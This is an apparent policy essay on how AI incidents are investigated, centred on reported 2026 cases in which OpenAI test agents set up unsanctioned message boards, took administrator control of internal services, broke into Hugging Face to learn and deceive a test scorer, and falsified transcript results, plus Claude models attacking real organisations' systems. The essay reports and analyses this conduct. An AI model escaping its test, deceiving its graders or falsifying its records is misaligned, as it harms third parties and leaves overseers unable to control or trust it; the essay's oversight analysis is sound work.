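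Another developer's model could have reread a sample of the transcripts, but OpenAI probably would not have sent confidential material to a competitor. An open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computers, would have avoided that problem. The Record reported that Hugging Face had to use one to analyse the attack because the safety filters on leading commercial models blocked requests containing the attackers' commands. The filters on Sol also obstructed the METR team until OpenAI switched them off. A future investigator will need an unfiltered model from the first day.

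### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI published its own technical report on August 26, at the same time as the outside investigators' report. OpenAI's report covered a longer period in less detail.

| Subject | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | June 26 to July 13, with nearly all records from July 7 or later | Early May to late July |
| Why the agents attacked Hugging Face | Mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make a cheat look genuine | To find the solutions |
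| Tampering with records | At least 96 transcripts contain false results | No attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see |
| Warnings before the attack | Not among the agreed questions | Staff saw signs in May, June and early July |
| Role of training | Not among the agreed questions | Cheating and the more serious unauthorised messages increased during training |
| OpenAI's own systems | Mostly outside the agreed period | Agents gained administrator control of parts of its research infrastructure |

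The difference over motive affects the remedy. The outsiders found that the agents had worked out how to produce any flag within hours of starting to communicate. The agents looked for ways to deceive an automatic scorer that they thought would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. Storing the answers somewhere safer could help if the agents wanted to steal them, but it would not have removed their motive to deceive the scorer.

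OpenAI's explanation does have some basis. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, the team's AI analysts classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' work. Many agents expressed both motives.

The two accounts of tampering are harder to reconcile. OpenAI may have been referring to different logs, or only to attempts to rewrite earlier entries, which the outsiders also never saw succeed. OpenAI had read the outsiders' drafts, but the outsiders did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not question the company about the discrepancy.

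The outside investigators also supplied most of the public evidence about how the agents treated one another and the people in charge of them:

- One agent acted as a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board.
- Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others, sometimes under pressure from agents acting as recruiters.
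- Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.
- The team searched every transcript for agents that thought of alerting a human. It found between three and six, and none of them did it.

Only OpenAI could describe the warnings its staff had missed. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after that service failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI made some repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, the day before the start of the events that led to the attack.

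OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not understood the significance of the messages. That may be true, but no outsider has published a test of the claim. An investigator free to choose what to examine would have started with it, as the Kemeny Commission started with the engineer's memo that nobody acted on before the Three Mile Island accident.

### Objections to the terms

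*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) praises the three researchers and credits OpenAI for inviting them, but objects that the company that built the model and let it escape also chose the investigators and decided what they saw. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation had covered only a small part of the events, "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it.

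OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to the internal service that day, and July 13 because that was the date of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. These are sensible limits for a study of one break-in, but they leave out the earlier message boards and most of the damage at OpenAI. OpenAI had help checking its main findings from advisers including CrowdStrike, a security company hired to assist OpenAI's lawyers. The advisers' work may be excellent, but the public has not seen it separately from OpenAI's report.

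Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, rejected trade secrets as a reason to deny access to outside assessors. She said outside assessors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though those industries also care about their intellectual property.

In a footnote, the investigators acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They say this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell which sentences would have been different.

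OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had invited the researchers in and supported the publication of their report. The spokesperson said the collaboration set "an important precedent for the industry" and that OpenAI would use what it had learned to improve its support for future investigations.

### METR and Anthropic

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations and says neither had noticed the break-in.

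Anthropic then signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, on broader terms than OpenAI's. METR has eight weeks, which the two organizations can extend, and may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR.

In August, before METR had reported anything, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic's first search had missed and that the company came across while collecting transcripts for METR under the agreement. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

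Anthropic also revised its July account, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude seemed to believe its targets were simulated. Its researchers reran the model involved in the most serious incident from various points in the transcript and gave it clearer signs that the targets were real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks Claude tended to explain away inconvenient evidence, and it regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

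METR does not appear to have published its findings on these incidents. In November it released a separate study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. That study also shows how an investigation works when it depends on the company's consent. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to report the removal, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

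Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from competitors, but not for making the public rely on METR's word. A government investigator could at least have shown the evidence to a second expert.

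METR was still able to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models had posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. But the terms of review vary even within one company. For another review, in October, Anthropic had the right to veto publication, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers expect different terms in future.

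### Evaluators who stay

In September both companies promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Before an incident occurs, they could watch training, question staff and learn how the company stores its records. The METR team at OpenAI had to learn much of this during its six days.

Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic pays for the work directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators'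 access, reporting and funding, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should do no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture appears to fall short of that standard. Financial auditing had a similar problem, and after the Enron scandal Congress barred audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. In Accenture's favour, a large company can supply more people than the few small nonprofits in this field, and it has a reputation to protect with other clients. But an evaluator that hopes to sell the developer's products has a reason to judge them leniently.

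In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table describes their access as Mother Jones reported it, with Accenture's for comparison. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.)

| Evaluator | Access announced | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR, at OpenAI | Whatever access and resources the two agree | Narrower in scope than METR's own proposal of October |
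| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Four months of work inside the company | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to, and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Models, safety documents and researchers | OpenAI approves them in advance |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, partly to monitor training | The announcement does not define "deep access" |
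| Accenture, at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | No settled standards for access or reporting |

In its October proposal, METR said that an evaluator would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones reported that many researchers thought OpenAI's agreements fell short of the "employee-like access" its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

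Some of these limits are sensible, because each extra person with access to a frontier developer's code is another person a spy might recruit. Letting the company choose whom an evaluator may interview is much harder to defend, because the company could leave out an engineer who argued in June for stopping the test, if there was one.

An embedded evaluator is also an awkward choice to investigate an accident because, like a safety board that writes rules, it might have to investigate its own judgement. Its notes would be valuable evidence, but someone else should lead the inquiry.

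### What the companies' consent made possible

OpenAI's invitation led to a detailed public report 37 days after the company discovered its agents' role. A safety board often takes a year or more to complete a full report, and a court dispute over a subpoena could have lasted longer than the investigation. The outside investigators read the agents' raw reasoning, which developers rarely show to anyone, and published an explanation of the attack that differed from OpenAI's.

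But OpenAI had invited them to study only its agents and not its managers. A similar limit in the Alaska Airlines case would have let investigators examine the door plug but not ask what had happened in Boeing's factory. As a result, the public has to rely on OpenAI's account for the most important questions about prevention, such as why the tests continued after the June alert and whether the repairs will work. OpenAI did not have to respond to any of the investigators' findings, and Hugging Face had no representative on the team.

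These were also favourable cases, because both developers had already admitted what happened. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected much less help from an organisation with something to hide, and the same is probably true of AI companies. If a developer refuses every request, the public won't get even a redacted report. Cotra herself wrote after the investigation that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies volunteering to bring in outsiders or share data.

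A government board with compulsory powers would still have faced the same mass of transcripts and needed the same unreliable AI readers, and OpenAI's engineers might have been less forthcoming with it. But it could have set its own dates and stayed until it was satisfied. It could also have asked to rerun the model behind most of the attack, which the METR team never got to question. OpenAI has kept that model, encrypted and locked away, so rerunning it may still be possible if the company agrees.

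## What existing law lets governments investigate

OpenAI voluntarily let METR and Redwood read its records, but a government that wanted to send its own investigators would have needed legal authority. The new AI laws are often described as "incident reporting" laws, and a law of this kind can do three separate things: require a company to tell the authorities what happened, require the company to find out why, or let the authorities investigate for themselves. Without the power to investigate, the authorities can't properly check the company's account.

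The table separates these for four sets of rules. It relies mainly on descriptions of the statutes by Sidhu and colleagues, by Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, and in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation.

| Law and status | What the company must report | Deadline | Recipient | Duty to investigate itself | State's follow-up power |
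| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems. High-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise usually 15 | National market surveillance authority | Yes | Demand documents and data, sometimes source code |
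| EU AI Act, Article 55, for general-purpose models with systemic risk. In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 | The same harms; the Commission adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code of Practice | European AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | The Code asks for a root-cause analysis | Demand information and evaluate the model |
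| California, SB 53. In force since January 1, 2026 | Four types of "critical safety incident", three of which require serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | No separate duty | None for the office; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| New York, RAISE Act. Takes effect January 1, 2027 | California's four types | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No separate duty | The attorney general can seek penalties |

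Illinois took a different approach with SB 315, the first American law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Like an embedded evaluator, an auditor could be a useful witness after an accident but would be a poor choice to lead the inquiry.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI reported the attack to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, but the AI Act may not have required it to. Of the four harms in the Act's definition, only serious harm to property plausibly fits, and LawAI explains that "property" here seems to mean physical objects. Lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT.

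The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. One of their examples is a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI argues that the wording therefore covers a model that attacks someone else as well as a model under attack. That reading is sensible, but the guidelines do not bind courts.

The Act also applies mainly to models that a company has placed on the EU market. The research model behind most of the attack was unreleased, but a small share of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released that model on July 9, two days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. On a narrow reading of the Act, the duty to report the attack could depend on that release date.

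In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported the later Medicare breach. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the explanation.

California's definition is narrower in most respects. SB 53 covers unauthorised access to model weights, or loss of control of a model, only if it leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If a foreign government stole an unreleased model's weights, the developer might have no duty to tell California.

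The fourth type covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and the deception must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts, so this type could apply, but the developer is the first to judge how much the risk has increased. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the public does not know whether the unreleased model passed that threshold.

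New York first planned much higher harm thresholds but then adopted California's definition, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. The two states now share a definition that differs from the EU's. If an agent breaks into a company's network and injures nobody, its developer may have five days to report it to the EU under the Code of Practice but no duty to report it to California. Researchers who compare the two sets of reports could mistake a difference in definitions for a difference in safety.

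### What the authorities can do after a report

Of the authorities in the table, the European Commission has the strongest powers over developers of general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and other information from the developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to the source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

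In principle, then, the Commission could order questioning of the model behind most of the attack, a test METR never got to run. OpenAI could argue that the Act does not cover a model it never put on the market. The Commission also holds these powers as a regulator, to check compliance and assess risks, and has no duty to publish an account of what caused an incident.

For high-risk systems, Article 73 comes closer to the aviation rule on wreckage. The provider must investigate a serious incident, and before informing the authorities it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says that many agents will not count as high-risk. It also warns that dividing work between national authorities and the AI Office could delay intervention when an agent fails, and that governments struggle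 to pay for the technical expertise they need.

California's Office of Emergency Services learns much less. The developer has to give only the date of the incident, the reason the law covers it, a "short and plain" description, and whether the model was in internal use. According to LawAI, SB 53 does not let the office demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they decide which assessments to carry out. LawAI points out that a developer can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing its risks less thoroughly.

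Two other parts of SB 53 help a little. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* explains that a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which includes how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A developer that promised in its framework to investigate incidents would have to do so, but it could also promise very little. The law also protects employees who disclose serious risks and lets members of the public report incidents, according to the Governor of California (2025), so the state may learn what a company left out of its own reports.

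A California executive order directs state officials to recommend amendments to the law, including a definition that covers incidents like the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has asked the state to require monitoring of models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. LawAI wants the Office of Emergency Services to have the power to compel records and testimony, and developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years.

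### Consumer law and other general powers

Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US law and policy at LawAI, argues that American reporting duties give governments summaries without the power to follow up. This is true of SB 53, but American authorities also have broad powers under laws that do not mention AI, and they used several of these powers in 2026.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. About two weeks later, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an Axios source who said the FTC wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies.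 The source said the FTC also planned to seek testimony from the companies' top executives and send demands to other companies. If a company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a court to enforce its demand.

The FTC therefore has the compulsory powers that METR lacked, but its job is to decide whether a company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. OpenAI's marketing may matter more to the FTC's decision than the reason its agents started sharing messages. The law also keeps most of the documents the FTC obtains through these powers confidential, so the public may see only a complaint or a settlement, or nothing.

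The FTC can also conduct something closer to a safety investigation. It can order companies to answer questions for a study, even when it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law, and publish a report. It used this power in its 2024 inquiry into partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. A similar study of AI agents' escapes could give the public a general account of them, though the FTC would need people who can interpret transcripts. The agency's independence is also limited, because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to the White House's AI task force, and the president can dismiss him at will since *Trump v. Slaughter*.

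State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws. In August a coalition of them wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company "may have violated State and federal law", according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). In October eight states sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws.

California followed on November 16. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. These general-law claims do not depend on whether the attack meets SB 53's definition. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

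According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, Bonta wants a court to order monitoring and secure testing environments, along with penalties of $2,500 per violation. He has called the attack one of 80 known incidents. If the court counted each incident as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting violations differently could produce a much larger total. Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether repeated failures with the same cause are one incident or many.

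A lawsuit lets the state demand documents and question employees under oath. The state could use these powers to test OpenAI's explanation of why its tests continued after the June alert, one of the subjects METR's agreement left out. But the state's lawyers will look for evidence that helps them win, and a settlement could end the case before that evidence becomes public at trial.

Congressional committees can look more widely and publish what they find, as the House committee did with Boeing's documents. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) asked for such an investigation ten days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the incident. A committee can subpoena records and witnesses on any subject Congress could legislate on, including AI incidents. But the majority party usually decides whether to issue a subpoena, and enforcing one in court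 can take longer than the two years a Congress lasts.

Safety bodies for particular industries can already investigate some AI accidents. If a model's mistake derailed a train, the NTSB could open an investigation and subpoena the model's developer, much as it examined Uber's software after the Tempe crash. But it would have that authority only because the accident involved a train, so it could not investigate an AI agent that broke into a website.

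Arnold's claim is therefore right about the reporting laws but too pessimistic about American governments in general. LawAI says California's Department of Justice can already investigate AI incidents under its general powers, but argues for purpose-built powers as well. Events in 2026 support that argument, because the FTC issued its demands nearly three months after OpenAI's disclosure, and California sued nearly four months after it. OpenAI should have kept its records in the meantime, since American companies must preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A company whose near miss has not become public may not expect a lawsuit, and its logs could be gone before any official asks for them.

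### China's emergency plan

China treats AI failures as a possible public emergency. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for monitoring and prevention, according to Zhang and colleagues. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention, early warning, rescue, and recovery.

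Investigation comes in the last phase. China's Emergency Response Law requires the government that led the response to establish how and why the emergency happened, draw lessons, and report to the next level of government up. The state therefore has a duty to investigate and a designated recipient for the findings. American law does not provide this for AI incidents. But the Chinese officials who handled the emergency also investigate it, and their report may not reach the public. South Korean families objected to a similar conflict of interest after the Jeju Air crash.

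Separate guidelines from September 2025 apply the four phases to generative AI. They divide security incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommend that companies assess their own response afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding blameless reviews of what went wrong, which the plan does not include.

### Choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They identify seven choices that a designer has to make:

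- whether the purpose is learning or accountability
- who reports, and to whom
- whether reports cover safety, security or people's rights
- whether they cover hazards and near misses or only actual harm
- whether reporting is compulsory
- whether the person reporting can stay anonymous
- what the recipient does with a report.

A reporting system's purpose affects most of the other choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people are less willing to volunteer information to an agency that might fine them. California's arrangement is an awkward compromise between the two. Like NASA in the pilots' reporting system, the Office of Emergency Services cannot fine anyone. But the attorney general enforces the law and may also handle the reports, so a cautious company will probably have its lawyers write them.

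Voluntary reporting would avoid some of this caution, but it needs companies that want to take part. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, modelled on the one it runs for pilots, and only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener, since developers compete fiercely and share little about their models. They see a stronger case for requiring reports of severe harm and leaving reports of near misses and hazards voluntary.

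Compulsory reporting works only if the law's definitions don't give companies an easy way to avoid it. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws on data breaches, some of which exempted encrypted data. Companies in those states did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. SB 53 leaves a similar gap because it requires companies to report stolen model weights only if the theft results in death or injury.

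A deadline of a few days also leaves little time to find a cause. Wei and Heim suggest reporting in phases, with a short notice soon after discovery and a fuller account once the company has investigated. The EU's rules allow for this, while California makes later amendments optional. Phased reports would still contain only the company's version of events, but an investigator could compare the first notice with the last and ask about any change in the explanation.

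## Proposed AI investigation boards compared

On September 8, 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of LawAI called in The Guardian for a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. They wrote that no American agency had both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical facts of the attack on Hugging Face. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack had needed OpenAI's consent. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they modeled the proposed body on the NTSB. It would be able to compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved, and work with outside experts such as METR.

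Arnold and Llerena also proposed some protections for developers. An investigation would open only on a clear trigger and stay "bound to the incident", the law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority over the others. The limit to one incident needs careful wording. If the incident is the break-in of July 2026, a strict reading would exclude the message boards of May and the missed alert of June, much as OpenAI's agreement with METR did. A statute could confine the board to one event and still let it investigate that event's causes, however early they began.

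### Earlier proposals

The idea dates back to about 2016, when the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, also modelled on the NTSB. He wanted independent experts to review important algorithms before use, monitor them, and analyse their failures. A body that did all three would sometimes have to investigate a system it had approved.

Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) made a much more modest proposal for a voluntary national hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where companies could report AI failures, accidents and security breaches to the government.

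*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) combines investigation with enforcement, in three phases:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", which resembles the safety case for a North Sea platform. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that document.
2. The developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency coordinates emergency containment if necessary.
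3. The agency investigates the cause. It can test the model extensively, see some of its inner workings, and demand documents and technical results. It can then require the developer to fix the weakness.

Under this definition, an event can be an incident without causing harm. For example, if a developer claims that agents under test cannot reach the internet, the first outside connection is an incident. But the developer writes the claims, and if they were vague, few events would count as incidents. Because the agency would order repairs, it would also have the same conflict of interest as Shneiderman's board.

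### Five bills in Congress

Five bills from 2026 deal with AI incidents, and three would create a board. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September. Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in November. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed an AI Risk Board.

The other two bills have bipartisan sponsors in the House. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is mainly about stopping dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

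The table's entries for Warner's bill come from the bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). The other entries rely mostly on summaries, so "not mentioned" may only mean that a summary omitted a provision. The summaries come from Johnson and ExecutiveGov for Markey's bill, Infosecurity Magazine for the ROOT CAUSE Act, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) and the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu for the Kill Switch Act.

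| | Markey's board | ROOT CAUSE Act | Warner's board | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host agency | Independent, but coordinates with the Commerce Secretary | CISA | NIST | No board; Homeland Security gets reports and gives orders | No board; developers report to the government |
| Appointment | President and Senate; five members, at most three from one party | Rules on membership; details not mentioned | Five senior officials each choose at least one member; the Commerce Secretary adds outside experts | Does not apply | Does not apply |
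| Trigger | Major cyber incidents, including AI agents' hacks of federal systems or critical infrastructure | Majority vote after a major cyber incident | None; the board does not investigate | A serious safety incident | Any of four kinds of critical safety incident |
| Near misses | Yes, with a voluntary, anonymised reporting system | Not mentioned | NIST can list them in a database | Excludes events inside structured testing | Three of the four kinds require no harm |
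| Subpoena | Yes | Not mentioned | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Preservation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None for incidents | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Use in court | Board assigns no fault or liability | Board assigns no liability | Voluntary reports keep trade-secret protection | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Publication | Findings and recommendations | Recommendations; publication not mentioned | Anonymised public database | Not mentioned | Public register of developers |
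| Funding | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No sum for the board | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Markey's board looks most like the NTSB. It would have its own engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts, and it could examine gaps in federal oversight as well as companies' mistakes. But since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss its members at will. The limit on how many members can come from one party would not prevent this, because it applies only to appointments.

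The ROOT CAUSE board would sit inside CISA, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did. Because CISA defends federal networks, the board might have to investigate the agency that houses it. The new bill improves on the earlier board in one respect. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the new board would have to use published criteria for choosing cases, which witnesses had asked the Senate for in 2024.

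Warner's board would write technical evaluations and best practices. The proposal's handling of incidents is closer to cataloguing them than to investigating them. The director of NIST, not the board, would receive voluntary incident reports and identify "causal factors", such as how someone had deployed or misused the system. The director would have to consult the developer before publishing information about a safety incident.

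The catalogue could still help, because the bill covers any event that "materially increases" the danger to life, health, property or the environment. NIST would have 180 days to publish examples, and these could start an agreed list of near misses, which AI lacks. It would also give all reports of the same event a single identifier, so researchers would be less likely to count an incident more than once.

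The Kill Switch Act would give the government a power that a safety board should not hold. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), Homeland Security could order emergency action against a model that might cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. A developer that used its own controls to shut down or slow a model would have to report this within 15 days.

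The FRONTIER Act defines an incident better than California's law does. Its definition covers stolen model weights and loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except in a test designed to provoke deception. Trahan pressed for the bill after Anthropic's disclosures in July, saying "We can't run AI safety on the honor system", according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*.

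The bill grew out of a longer draft that would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If Congress revived that clause, it might remove the states' reporting duties before any federal investigator existed.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. Any that have not become law when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced. The ROOT CAUSE Act had only 46 days to pass before then. Federal AI bills rarely become law. As of August 3, the law firm Steptoe's selective tracker (2026) listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images.

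*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On election day, Markey replied to a post suggesting televised trials of technology executives by writing that Congress would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing". Committees could hold televised proceedings without a new law, but these would not be safety investigations.

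A new board needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. An override would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The need for Republican support favours the ROOT CAUSE Act, which already has sponsors from both parties, although Markey's bill would create the stronger investigator. Committee politics could also delay a board. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

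### The Hugging Face attack under the proposals

Suppose all these proposals had been law, with staff in place, on July 21, 2026 (day 1), when OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

Markey's board would have faced an argument about jurisdiction, because Hugging Face is a private company and may not count as critical infrastructure. If the board had won that argument, it could have issued subpoenas the same day for the agents' transcripts and staff messages about the June alert. The ROOT CAUSE board would first have had to vote. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control, but nobody would have had a clear duty to investigate it.

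The Kill Switch Act's exclusion for structured testing should not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents started inside a test but broke into computers that no tester controlled. The exclusion could cover the earlier events inside OpenAI, when agents set up unsanctioned message boards and took control of an internal service, although those were the warnings an official would most have wanted to receive.

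The 2025 incident regime might have covered them. If OpenAI had claimed in a national security case that its test agents stayed isolated from one another, the 24-hour deadline would have started when staff discovered the message boards. But a developer writes a national security case before releasing a model to the public, and the model behind most of the attack was unreleased.

By August 19, day 30, the researchers from METR and Redwood had finished their work at OpenAI. A government board reading the same transcripts would probably have been no further along. The actual official inquiries came later. Senator Josh Hawley had opened one by September 10, day 52, and had already called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026).

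On day 365, Markey's board could publish a report on OpenAI's managers as well as its agents, which no voluntary investigator has done. Warner's database might contain an anonymised entry if OpenAI had volunteered one, though every reader would recognise the company.

### A blackout that kills forty people

The following accident is invented. An electricity company uses an AI agent, built on a frontier developer's model, to schedule maintenance. One January night the agent finds a password in an old file, enters the control system and disconnects several substations. Part of the grid stays down for two days. Forty people die, some from the cold and some because their medical equipment stops.

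Three companies hold the evidence. The developer has the model weights and training records, but does not store this customer's transcripts. The electricity company has the agent's instructions and the control-room logs. The only transcript is on a machine rented from a cloud company, which erases such machines when a customer shuts them down.

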